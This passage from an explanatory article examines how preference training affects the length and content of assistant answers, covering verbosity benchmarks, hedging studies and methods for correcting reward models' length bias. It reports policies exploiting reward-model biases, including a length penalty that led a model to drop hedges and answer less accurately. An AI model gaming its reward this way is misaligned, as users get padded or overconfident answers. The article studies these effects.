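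Open models such as Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 should provide better evidence, because the Allen Institute has released versions from each stage of training. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared the two families after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Many differences in structure and formatting became pronounced during SFT, before any preference training. Later stages increased some, such as differences in the models' use of headings, and reduced others, such as differences in how densely they used lists. These results measure how far apart the answers are, so they don't establish whether each stage made answers longer or shorter.

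Qiu and colleagues also compared 18 recent models on the same prompts. Two answers from the same model differed in length by 486 characters on average, and two answers from different models by 1,511. Among 15 models from five families, the difference between models grew by 31.5% from 2024 to 2026. Current training methods do not push all assistants towards the same length.

Developers now try to control length during preference training. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes promoting concise answers at this stage for Olmo 3 Instruct, the version meant for everyday questions. For the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model, DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 42.2 to 69.7. That score is a win rate adjusted to reduce the advantage of longer answers, so the improvement is unlikely to come from length alone. Later reinforcement learning improved the model's mathematics but lowered this score to 59.8.

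### Reasoning traces are a separate matter

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, so token counts can rise because the model works on a problem for longer, even if the final answer stays the same length. Training for this kind of reasoning usually rewards correct results, as checked by a program or another model, rather than the answers a rater finds more helpful.

Reinforcement learning does not always make reasoning longer. In *Olmo 3*, the reasoning version's outputs shrank slightly during reinforcement learning, then slowly grew. Earlier training stages had already taught it to write traces of up to 32,000 tokens. In *DeReason*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model on science and mathematics problems and found that changes in length depended heavily on the starting model. When they began with an SFT model, high-scoring responses shrank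 from about 4,200 tokens to 3,000. When they began with the base model, responses at every score level started at about 1,200 tokens. High-scoring responses then stayed that long or grew, while low-scoring ones shrank to under 500.

The training algorithm can also affect length. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) compares two algorithms for training on questions with checkable answers. One model averaged 2,611 tokens under the first and 3,940 under the second, and a larger model averaged 6,757 and 11,014. Neither difference reflects raters' taste for explanation. A total that combines reasoning with the final answer is therefore weak evidence of whether preference training makes a model give users more unprompted content.

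### A reward that discourages unrequested material

*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) presents FLIP, a method that computes a reward without judging whether the answer is good. A small language model reads the answer without seeing the prompt, then guesses the prompt. The reward, from 0 to 1, is the overlap between the words of the guess and those of the real prompt.

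Suppose a user asks "Can I freeze cooked rice?" A focused answer might lead to the guess "Can you freeze cooked rice?", which shares four of its five words with the original and gets a reward of 0.8. An answer that also discusses rice in Asian cooking might lead to "Explain how to store cooked rice and its role in Asian diets", which shares only two words with the question and gets about 0.24. Unrequested material can thus lower the reward. FLIP doesn't simply favour the shortest answer, though, because a bare "Yes." could answer almost any yes-or-no question and would also get a low reward.

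Wang, Brahman and colleagues used FLIP to train a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model that had already been through DPO. Its average score on five tests rose from 62.3 to 64.6 or 64.9, depending on the size of the model that made the guesses. They report that responses did not become correspondingly longer, although they give no figures. They had set β to zero, so if the reward had favoured longer responses, no KL penalty would have limited their growth by keeping the policy near its starting point.

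The share of responses that repeated the whole prompt word for word fell from 5.3% to 2.3%, and the share that repeated part of it fell from 29.3% to 20.3%. Paraphrases of the prompt stayed at about 35%. Restating the question was a more obvious danger because it would make the question easier to guess. The figures come from a test of following precise instructions, and the model also writes reasoning traces, so its answers to everyday questions may have changed differently.

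## What the added text contains

Borisov and colleagues show how four assistants answered "What is the largest planet in our solar system?", a question that one word answers completely. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered "Jupiter". Claude Sonnet 4.5 added the planet's diameter in miles and kilometres and stated that all the other planets would fit inside it. Gemini 3 Pro gave a bulleted list of facts about Jupiter's size. DeepSeek V3.2 gave a longer list, which included the Great Red Spot, and finished by naming Jupiter again.

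The question comes from YapBench, their test of how far a reply runs beyond the minimal sufficient answer. Its 304 prompts fall into three categories:

- 60 empty or vague inputs, such as "...", "42" or "it doesn't work", for which a request for clarification or an "OK." is enough;
- 126 questions with a single short answer, such as "Who wrote 1984?";
- 118 requests for one line of code, such as "Count lines in file.txt using wc".

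The count of extra characters leaves out Markdown symbols and any reasoning that the model reports separately. Borisov and colleagues take the median score in each category and average the three medians. "The capital of France is Paris." is 26 characters longer than "Paris", so a score of around 30 usually means only that a model answered in a full sentence.

They ran the test for a January 2026 paper, so it covers no model released since. The full table has 76 entries, with some models appearing twice because the researchers tested them with reasoning on and off. These are a few of them:

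| Model | Vague input | Single fact | One line of code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 27 | 263 | 4 | 98 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 100.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 283.5 | 130 | 441.5 | 285 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 234.5 | 303 | 741 | 426.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

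Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 have nearly the same average verbosity, but Grok adds the most text when answering factual questions, while GPT-5 adds the most when responding to vague inputs. A single verbosity figure would not show this difference.

### Guesses, background and formatting

When an input is vague, models often guess what it means and answer accordingly. Given only "42", Gemini 3 Flash explained the number's role in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, then moved on to molybdenum, rainbows, the baseball player Jackie Robinson and the asterisk. GPT-5.2 also mentioned the novel, but then asked for context. Given "1", DeepSeek V3.2 wrote in its reasoning trace, "Since the instruction is to be helpful, I'll assume the user wants information", and produced a paragraph about the number one. The researchers had sent no instructions. The trace fits a trained habit of supplying information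 when in doubt, although reasoning traces are not reliable evidence of what caused an answer.

The text added to factual answers is mostly background. When asked who discovered penicillin, DeepSeek V3.2 praised the question, named Alexander Fleming, described the mould in his dish, the later work at Oxford and the Nobel Prize, and ended with a summary. Some of this background is useful, because the Oxford team turned Fleming's discovery into a drug. When asked for the largest desert, Gemini 3 Pro explained that Antarctica counts as one because it gets so little rain or snow. Without that explanation, many readers would think the answer was wrong. The model then listed the three largest deserts, which is harder to justify.

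Models tend to add explanation and formatting when asked for a one-line command. Asked for the Git command that displays the state of a working directory, Claude Sonnet 4.5 only needed to answer "git status". It put the command under a heading and added a list of what the command shows, sample output and several variants. The variants might help a beginner, but the user had already described what the command does. One-line commands had the highest excess of the three categories for 50 of the 76 entries.

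### What the ranking says about training

The least verbose model in the table, GPT-3.5 Turbo, is one of the oldest, and OpenAI trained it with RLHF. RLHF therefore doesn't always produce a model that pads simple answers. RLHF may still have lengthened this model's answers, but nobody outside OpenAI can check by running the same test on the version from just before RLHF.

Newer models were slightly wordier on average. Among the 57 models with known release dates, the correlation between date and excess length was 0.21, so release date accounts for about 4% of the variation. If there were no trend, a correlation at least this strong would occur roughly 12% of the time.

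Individual developers' models changed much more than this, and not always in the same direction. Between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2, the excess on one-line commands fell from 616 characters to 21, while the excess on vague inputs rose from 78.5 to 190. The Chinese developer Z.ai cut the average from 1,427 characters in GLM-4.5 to 66 in GLM-4.7. Turning reasoning on halved the average for DeepSeek V3.2, tripled it for Qwen-Plus and made almost no difference for Claude Opus 4.5. The reasoning itself doesn't count towards the score.

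Changes this large between versions suggest that developers can alter how much a model pads its answers, and that padding is not an unavoidable result of making models more capable. But Borisov and colleagues tested only finished products, so their results can't identify the stage at which the models began to pad.

### Calculations that nobody needed

GPT-3.5 Turbo's brevity may be limited to certain kinds of question. In *Over-Reasoning and Redundant Calculation of Large Language Models*, Chiang and Lee (2024) took school mathematics problems and replaced the final question with one asking for a number the problem already stated. An earlier version of ChatGPT, built on the same family of models as GPT-3.5 Turbo, did a lot of unnecessary work on these questions. In one problem, Albert buys two large pizzas with 16 slices each and two small ones with 8 each, and the new question is how many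 slices a large pizza has. Llama 2 70B Chat calculated that Albert could eat 48 slices in a day and never answered the question.

Chiang and Lee counted an answer as redundant if it contained a mathematical operator such as + or =. They also tried adding a sentence that let the model skip its reasoning if the question was simple enough.

| Model | Answers with calculation | Accuracy without calculation | Accuracy with calculation | Answers with calculation when allowed to skip it |
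|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 47.1% | 96.6% | 60.7% | 25.7% |
| Claude 2 | 74.7% | 98.8% | 84.8% | 40.7% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 80.3% | 87.7% | 46.3% | 54.4% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 88.6% | 80.2% | 36.3% | 32.7% |

Answers with calculations were much less accurate, though flaws in the questions may explain some of the difference. A language model wrote the questions, and about 15% were faulty, for example because they were ambiguous or did need a calculation. Google's PaLM, by contrast, often gave its answer first and calculated afterwards, and its accuracy was about 41% with or without a calculation. This suggests that needless calculation lowers accuracy mainly when it comes before the answer and the answer depends on it.

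Chiang and Lee's proposed explanation is that reward models favour long answers. They had no access to the reward models behind these assistants, so they asked GPT-4 and ChatGPT to judge pairs of answers. When the long answer was wrong and the short one was right, GPT-4 chose the long one 34% of the time, and ChatGPT did so consistently. The judges were told to ignore length, but they were also told to consider "depth" and "level of detail", and the short answer was only ever "The answer is" and a number. Some of the preference may therefore reflect those instructions.

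Another result suggests that preference training is not the only cause. Alpaca and Vicuna, two assistants trained without RLHF, gave redundant answers about 40% of the time. They learned from text written by OpenAI's models, so they may have copied the habit from assistants with preference training. Chiang and Lee also suggest that fine-tuning on worked solutions could teach a model to calculate whenever a question looks mathematical.

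### Extra words when the model is unsure

Uncertainty may lead models to add words even without any preference for length. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) asked 14 models questions about research papers, novels and other material. The correct answers were all at most three words long. They instructed the models to be as concise as possible and to use a single phrase if they could, and they counted any reply of more than three tokens as verbose. By this strict measure, GPT-4o was verbose in 29.4% of its replies on average, ranging from 15% on one set of questions to 50.4% on another. Llama 3 70B had the lowest average, at 13.6%.

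The researchers then read verbose replies that were at least partly wrong and found five patterns. Some replies were vague. For example, when asked for the size of a dataset with 3,029 items, a model replied that it was very large. Some listed several possible answers, such as "Pig, donkey, rabbit" for a question about bunny costumes. Others repeated the question, added details, or added formatting.

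Verbose replies contained less of the correct answer than concise ones. Their recall, the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the reply, was 12 points lower on average across all the models and datasets, even though this measure should if anything favour longer replies. Zhang and colleagues also found that longer replies came with more uncertainty in the models they examined for it. They suggest that when no informative word stands out as a likely start, the model begins with something safe, such as a phrase from the question, and then has to keep going to finish the sentence.

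Hard questions could cause both the extra words and the errors, so making a model write less would not necessarily make it more accurate. The connection between length and success also varies by task. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026) looked at messages to a "builder" model in a cooperative task. The correlation between a message's length and whether the resulting move was correct was small for every model, and the shortest messages were not reliably worse.

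Uncertainty about the answer can't explain the added facts about Jupiter, since all four assistants could name the largest planet. It could explain some hedging on difficult questions, and doubt about what the user wants could explain the overview of the number 42. Preference training might strengthen either effect if raters favour replies that cover several possibilities.

### Comparing content before and after training

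Researchers have to classify the content of answers to find out what training adds, and any classification scheme involves judgments about value. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) sorts answer text into categories such as explanation, conversational extras and redundancy. If a model is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris", then adds that it is a centre of art and culture, this scheme labels the addition as helpful information, whereas YapBench would count it as excess.

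Counting words from a fixed list avoids such judgments but causes other errors. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) identifies caution by searching for terms such as "risk", "safety", "dangerous" and "consult a". That list would miss the earlier warning that warm rice can contain a toxin, which uses none of the terms, and would count an answer about an airline's safety record as cautious.

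Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, took answers from Llama 2 7B Chat and checked how highly the base model ranked each token. The base model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% among its top three. The rest were mostly words that set the tone or structure of an answer: "Thank" at the start, "However" before a caveat, phrases that introduce a list, apologies, invitations to ask more questions, and "Remember" before closing advice.

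The changed tokens include the openings of several kinds of unprompted content, so their small share understates how much text the training added. Once the chat model has written "However", the base model can easily predict the rest of the caveat, but it might never have started one. Lin and colleagues found similar changes in Vicuna and Mistral Instruct, which had been through supervised fine-tuning but not RLHF, so preference training is not needed to produce them.

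Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared the same base and chat models on 434 controversial questions that could technically be answered yes or no. The chat model's answers were about 11 times as long. The base model usually took one side, and often took different sides when asked again. The chat model usually presented both sides in a single answer, and it left out little that was useful in the base model's attempts. Much of the added text was thus information a user could otherwise have got only by asking the base model several times. But the chat model had been through both fine-tuning and RLHF, and adding three example answers to the base model's prompt, without any training, made the base model's answers more than five times as long.

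Only one of these studies both isolates preference training and classifies content. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Mistral 7B on example conversations and then trained it with DPO, saving ten versions during each stage. They had the model write a message at each of the supporter's turns in real emotional-support conversations. They recorded whether each message contained a follow-up question, a request for clarification, or only an acknowledgement of what the person had said.

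| Share of messages | Human supporters | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | 27.9% | 20.0% | 16.0% |
| Acknowledgement only | 12.9% | 12.1% | 19.1% |
| Request for clarification | 3.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

Follow-up questions became less common and acknowledgements more common, although the margins of error overlap for both. The change in timing was clearer. As DPO went on, the model's choices of when to use each of the three kinds of message matched the human supporters' choices less and less, while fine-tuning had no consistent effect. This result comes from a single training run, but final models from another family also matched people less after training on human preferences.

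The preference data suggest a reason. In UltraFeedback, the AI-labelled dataset that Shaikh and colleagues used for DPO, 13.8% of preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones. A model trained on such data learns to answer when it could have asked a question. In one of the conversations, a person with a new job was sad that friends were upset about it. The human supporter asked whether the person was happy about the job. GPT-3.5 offered sympathy and then an unrequested reminder beginning "Remember, it's okay to". A question might have shown whether the reminder was relevant. The same tendency would explain some of the guesses at the meaning of "42".

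This evidence is far from complete. Shaikh and colleagues did not count explanations, background facts or caveats, and a supporter's question about someone's feelings differs from an assistant's offer to write more. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) has a checklist for offers and teasers meant to prolong a conversation, such as "Try it and let me know!". Applying it to versions of a model saved before and after preference training could provide some of the missing evidence.

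Research on finished assistants shows that the extra content can be indiscriminate. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compared advice from four models on 11,565 posts with the highest-scoring human reply to each. The human replies leaned slightly towards confident statements such as "you need to leave", while the models hedged more and added reassurance to their assessments. People used the language of therapy far more on some topics than on others, while the models used it much more evenly across topics. The top-voted reply isn't necessarily the best advice, since forum members may reward bluntness for its own sake, but reassurance given to nearly everyone can't depend much on what each person needs.

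### Whether the additions are true

None of these studies checks the added claims one by one. Borisov and colleagues deliberately ignore accuracy, because almost any assistant can answer their questions correctly. Their examples show that the additions can be wrong even when the answer is right. Grok 4.1 Fast correctly named Mercury as the smallest planet, then said that Pluto is larger in diameter, even though the same reply gave diameters of 4,879 km for Mercury and 2,377 km for Pluto.

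They describe the additions about Jupiter as correct, but one of them is also doubtful. DeepSeek V3.2's answer included the claim that the Great Red Spot had been raging for at least 400 years, but astronomers first reported a spot on Jupiter in the 1660s.

Each added claim makes an answer more likely to contain an error. If each claim has a 98% chance of being true and the errors are independent, ten claims are all true only 82% of the time. The evidence that longer answers are less accurate is indirect. In the experiment by Lake and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to the controversial questions were about a quarter as long as Llama 2 Chat's, and GPT-4 rated them higher for factual accuracy (4.65 out of 5, against 4.26) but much lower for depth. These are different models, however, and GPT-3.5 Turbo may be more accurate regardless of length. The evidence lacks a comparison of error rates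 in the direct answer and in the additions, for the same model before and after preference training.

### When people want more than they asked for

Some additions are ones a knowledgeable person would also make. In a café experiment by Tsvilodub and colleagues, people usually mentioned the iced coffee when a customer asked for iced tea. This fits a theory in linguistics that a good answer helps with the decision behind the question. Listing fewer options does not ensure that they are relevant. After seeing one example of a good reply, GPT-3 stopped listing everything on offer, but 8% of its replies then suggested something irrelevant, which people almost never did.

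A false premise is an even clearer case. Suppose a cook asks how many minutes of reheating will make rice safe after a night on the counter. Any number would be misleading, because reheating does not destroy the toxin. The minimal sufficient answer therefore includes that correction, even though the cook didn't ask for it. Borisov and colleagues plan to add prompts of this kind to YapBench, with a brief correction as the ideal reply. They also plan to add tasks that call for detail, such as teaching.

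Warnings are harder to judge because their value depends on the reader. When a cook's experience is unknown, there is good reason to mention the toxin if the danger is real and the warning is short. A general reminder to be careful in the kitchen isn't justified in the same way, because it would protect nobody.

Developers' published guidance also leaves much to judgment. HelpSteer3 raters had to decide whether an extra explanation was relevant, and the Model Spec leaves open whether code should come with an explanation by default. Borisov and colleagues sent their prompts without any standing instructions about whether to explain, so the headings and sample output around "git status" show what Claude Sonnet 4.5 does by default.

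## Attempts to correct for length, and their side effects

Developers who want shorter answers can change the reward instead of the instructions. This also tests whether length can be separated from quality. If it can, a policy trained on the corrected reward should write shorter answers that are no worse. In 2023, balancing the preference data and restraining the policy during training gave mixed results on this test. Later corrections act on the reward more directly.

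### A penalty per token

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount for each token:

corrected reward = reward − α × length

In the earlier idealised example, a bonus of 0.005 points per token lengthened the best policy's answers from 100 tokens to 212.5. Setting α to 0.005 would cancel the bonus and keep answers at 100 tokens, but setting it to 0.008 would shrink them to 32.5. Developers therefore need a good estimate of the bonus, which differs from one reward model to another.

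In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) subtracted 0.001 points per character from the scores of eight reward models. They used each one to rank up to 184 language models, then compared its ranking with one based on GPT-4's judgments. The penalty usually improved the agreement, but the rank correlation for Eurus-RM-7B stayed at 0.87, and the correlation for InternLM2-7B fell from 0.89 to 0.72. The researchers attribute this to reward models scoring on different scales.

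Park and colleagues added a similar penalty to DPO. It shortened answers, but Lamparth and colleagues point out that the win rate fell from about 56% to 45% in one summarization setting. The two teams disagree about whether that drop, which comes from single training runs, is statistically significant.

### Separate scores for length and quality

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, tried to separate the two inside the reward model. ODIN has two final layers, or heads, which share the rest of the network. One gives a quality score Q and the other a length score L. Their sum has to explain the raters' choices through the Bradley–Terry formula, while training also minimises

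|correlation of Q with length| − correlation of L with length

This pushes everything related to length into L. Developers then discard L and train the policy on Q alone. The results below come from a test set of human-written and human-ranked conversations.

| | Ordinary reward model | ODIN's quality head |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between score and length | 0.45 | −0.03 |
| Accuracy on all pairs | 70.1% | 69.2% |
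| Accuracy when raters preferred the longer answer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy when raters preferred the shorter answer | 39.3% | 45.4% |

The correlation with length disappeared with almost no loss of accuracy, but the quality head still chose longer answers more often than the raters did. Raters preferred the longer answer in 66% of the pairs, so the figures in the last two rows imply that the ordinary reward model chose it about 78% of the time and the quality head about 73%. The quality head can still favor longer answers without a correlation because the correlation is calculated across answers to different prompts, while each pair contains two answers to the same prompt.

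Chen and colleagues then trained policies from Vicuna-7B, a small assistant that wrote about 220 tokens per answer. They compared policies with similar average lengths so that a judge's preference for long answers would not decide the result. GPT-4 scored the ODIN policies higher when answers averaged 210 tokens or more. Eight college students also preferred them to policies trained with a per-token penalty, most clearly at 260 tokens. ODIN produced better answers of a given length, though not necessarily shorter ones.

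### Subtracting the length trend

Huang and colleagues leave the reward model alone and correct its scores afterwards. They assume that

score = true quality + b(length)

where b is some smooth curve. To estimate it, they plot scores against lengths, fit a curve that gives nearby points the most weight, and subtract it. Across 33 reward models, this reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.29 to 0.02. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, rose by about 3 points, compared with just over 2 for the fixed penalty.

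They also used the corrected scores to choose preference pairs for DPO. These are the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct with the FsfairX reward model:

| | Length-controlled win rate | Mean characters | Average on eight ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 23.9% | 1,967 | 62.7 |
| DPO with original scores | 41.8% | 2,404 | 60.5 |
| DPO with a fixed penalty | 50.0% | 1,989 | 61.8 |
| DPO with the trend subtracted | 51.4% | 1,867 | 61.9 |

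Both corrections removed nearly all the growth in length and raised the win rate, so most of the extra text from ordinary DPO seems to have been unnecessary here.

Subtracting the length trend from scores is only valid if true quality does not depend on length on average. Suppose that scores rise by 1 point between 100 and 300 words, and that half of the rise reflects useful detail. Subtracting the trend removes the full point, so good long answers lose the half point they earned through useful detail. Huang and colleagues provide a setting for subtracting only part of the trend, but the scores don't show how much of it reflects useful detail.

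Fitting one curve to answers from many prompts causes a further problem, as in this invented example:

| Prompt | Words | Original score | After subtracting 0.01 per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick question | 100 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Quick question | 200 | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| Request for an essay | 500 | 5.2 | 0.2 |
| Request for an essay | 600 | 5.4 | −0.6 |

A straight line fitted to all four points rises by 0.01 per word, mainly because the essays score higher than the quick answers. For either prompt alone, the rise is only 0.002 per word. Subtracting the line brings the overall correlation between length and score to zero, but the shorter answer to each prompt now scores 0.8 points higher, whereas the longer one scored 0.2 higher before. The policy learns from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so it would learn to write shorter answers.

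Lamparth and colleagues found reversals like this when they retested the method on five reward models, with 64 answers to each prompt. On general prompts, the average size of the pooled correlation fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Correlations among answers to the same prompt behaved quite differently:

| Reward model | General prompts, before | General prompts, after | School mathematics, before | School mathematics, after |
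|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.06 | −0.10 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.13 | −0.07 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.07 | −0.14 | −0.01 | 0.13 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.09 | −0.23 | −0.02 | 0.07 |

The correction worked well for DeBERTa, the old model with a strong length bias, but it made the newer models favor short answers to general prompts and long answers to mathematics problems. When the researchers chose the top-scoring answer to each mathematics problem, the correction reduced AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%.

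A method from Fein and colleagues did better in the same retest. It compares long and short answers to the same prompt, finds the direction in the reward model's internal activations that distinguishes them, and removes it. All five correlations on general prompts moved closer to zero. For four of the five models, answers chosen with the correction beat those chosen without it in 51.5% to 54.4% of length-controlled comparisons. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, they won only 46.2%.

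### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

Developers can also add counterfactual pairs to a reward model's training data, each made up of an answer and a rewritten version of it. If the rewriting changes only the wordiness, the model can learn from these pairs how much to value length when quality stays the same, which it cannot learn from balanced data.

The effect of the new pairs depends on how they are labeled. Suppose a reward model detects only length, and the longer answer won 600 of its 1,000 training pairs. The model will learn a bonus of ln(600/400), or 0.41 points, for the longer answer. Adding 200 pairs in which the shorter version always wins cancels the bonus, and adding 1,000 turns it into a penalty of 0.85 points. If the developers instead label the new pairs as ties, by letting each version win half the time, adding 1,000 pairs reduces the bonus to 0.20, and no number of them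 can reverse it.

Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on counterfactual data for the five features they had studied, including length. The models' average rate of disagreement with the human majority across these features fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their performance on RewardBench held up.

### Length-controlled win rates

Evaluations of finished models need a correction too if the judge favours long answers. AlpacaEval, a widely used test, has GPT-4 compare each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) fits the judge's choices with a regression that, in simplified form, is

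P(model preferred to baseline) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(M + D + X)))

The method fits M, the model's general quality, D, the effect of the difference in length, and X, how well the prompt suits the model. It then sets D to zero and predicts the win rate again. If M is 0.1, D is 0.3 and X is 0, the model wins 60% of the time before the correction and 52% after it.

The corrected ranking has a 0.98 correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between answers from anonymous models. Proprietary models, which often wrote shorter answers, generally moved up. Open models trained with RLHF lost the most, which fits the suspicion that their developers had benefited from GPT-4's tendency to favor long answers. The correction also makes the test harder to manipulate. Huang and colleagues report that it lowered a measure of how much a model's win rate varies between prompts for brief, normal and wordy answers,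 from 27.9% to 11.0%. Length still has some influence after the correction. Lamparth and colleagues cite a model whose corrected win rate ranged from 23% to 29% when only the requested length changed.

Setting D to zero is justified if, for a given model and prompt, longer answers win only because they are longer. Suppose a model adds a warning about toxins whenever a question about food calls for one. Its answers are then longer and better in the same cases, so the regression attributes the improvement to length and the correction removes it from the score. The prediction is also less reliable for a model that nearly always writes twice as much as the baseline, because few of its answers can be compared with baseline answers of equal length.

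The agreement with Chatbot Arena suggests that the correction mostly removes a preference for length that GPT-4 had but voters did not share. That agreement can't show whether the voters' preferences about length were justified.

### Letting length count for some prompts

The corrections so far treat length in the same way for every prompt. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that a request to explain something simply calls for detail, while a question about what makes garlic taste spicy does not. Their reward model has separate quality and length heads, as in ODIN, but keeps both:

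reward = quality score + w(prompt) × length score

A third head reads the prompt and sets the weight w. The experiments compared this adaptive method with two that suppress length everywhere, using the WebGPT data, with GPT-4o judging the trained policies. The policies started from a model that averaged 198 tokens per answer.

| | Ordinary reward model | Balanced data | ODIN | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
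| Accuracy | 62.2% | 59.1% | 57.9% | 63.2% |
| Errors when raters chose the shorter answer | 64.2% | 37.2% | 39.1% | 46.6% |
| Errors when raters chose the longer answer | 19.5% | 44.3% | 45.1% | 30.5% |
| Policy's mean length in tokens | 261 | 125 | 206 | 228 |
| Policy's wins and losses against the ordinary policy | – | 25% and 45% | 28% and 31% | 37% and 28% |

Suppressing length on every prompt clearly hurt performance. The balanced-data policy wrote less than half as much as the ordinary one and lost far more comparisons than it won. On prompts where raters had chosen the longer answer, it lost 56% of comparisons and won 20%. The accuracy of ODIN's reward model fell by over 4 points, compared with less than 1 in Chen and colleagues' own test. Reward models trained on WebGPT learn little besides length, so removing length may have left ODIN with less information for judging answers.

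The two error rates are weaker evidence for the adaptive method than they seem. Bu and colleagues call a prompt "length-sensitive" if the rater chose the longer answer and "length-neutral" otherwise. Any reward model that gives less credit for length will tend to do better on the second group and worse on the first, even if it can't identify which prompts call for detail. Overall accuracy is a fairer test, because the method sets the weight from the prompt alone. Accuracy rose by 1 point here, but with two other base models it was slightly below the ordinary reward model's.

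Better evidence comes from four online forums, including ones on baking and legal advice, where the adaptive model's reliance on length varied roughly as people's ratings did. The policy also beat longer answers on both groups of prompts, which is encouraging.

### A penalty that made answers less accurate

These experiments measured little besides length and general quality. Lamparth and colleagues looked for other changes. They studied what they call reward bias substitution, in which removing one bias from the reward leads the policy to exploit another.

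The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small assistant from Meta, against a Skywork reward model from 2025. The training algorithm, GRPO, sampled four answers to each prompt and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. They subtracted 0, 0.04 or 0.08 points per token from the reward and trained four policies at each setting, each with a different random seed. Each run lasted 600 steps, with answers capped at 256 tokens.

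They then measured the length of the policies' answers to general prompts. They also asked the policies 1,000 trivia questions and had them state the probability that each answer was right. Calibration error is the typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| | Before training | No penalty | 0.04 per token | 0.08 per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
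| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Mean stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

Training without a penalty lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, or about 6%. This figure doesn't measure all the length that preference training adds, because the cap limited growth and Meta had already tuned the starting model as an assistant.

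The stronger penalty shortened answers by 34 tokens compared with no penalty, and trivia accuracy fell by 15 points. The model's confidence also became less reliable at predicting which answers were right, with its score falling from 0.72 to 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing. Training without the penalty caused neither drop, so the penalty must be responsible. The weaker penalty, 0.04, produced smaller changes of borderline statistical significance.

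Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the policy dropped its hedges. Reward models tend to score confident answers higher, and hedges take up tokens, so leaving them out both raises the reward and reduces the length penalty. The researchers did not test this directly. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points, so most of the increase in calibration error came from the policy being wrong more often without lowering its stated confidence. The proposed mechanism explains these additional errors less well than it explains the missing hedges.

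The unchanged multiple-choice score suggests that the policy had not lost its knowledge in general, although choosing a letter is easier than recalling a name. The size of the drop is also uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for trivia accuracy under the stronger penalty runs from 29% to 52%. The experiment used one starting model, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and the researchers did not check whether the policy refused to answer more often.

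Flattery is another possible side effect. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjusting for the model and the post. Disagreeing tactfully takes extra words, which a length penalty discourages. In the training experiment, however, the penalty did not clearly change how often the policy abandoned its answers when a user questioned them.

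### Why a fixed set of answers cannot reveal the shift

Researchers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. The formula for the increase in mean length helps to explain why this isn't enough. In the same idealised setting, if a correction removes the bonus for length, the average of any other feature of the policy's answers changes by

− bonus removed per token × covariance of length and the feature / β

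The covariance, which measures how far two quantities vary together, comes from the starting model's answers. Suppose the bonus is 0.005 per token, β is 0.04, and lengths have a standard deviation of 30 tokens. Suppose also that stated confidence has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and a correlation of −0.2 with length, because longer answers contain more hedging. The covariance is then −0.2 × 30 × 10, or −60, and removing the bonus raises average confidence by 0.005 × 60 / 0.04, or 7.5 points. If the correlation were +0.2, confidence would fall by 7.5 points. Accuracy can also shift in either direction, depending on whether its correlation with length is positive or negative.

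A fixed test set normally contains answers from other models, so it doesn't reveal this covariance. Lamparth and colleagues prove this with four hypothetical starting models that share the same reward model, correction and test set. The correction improves the first two models and makes the other two worse. In the second and third, it also shifts another irrelevant feature. Every possible score on the test set is the same in all four cases, even if the testers know the true quality of each answer.

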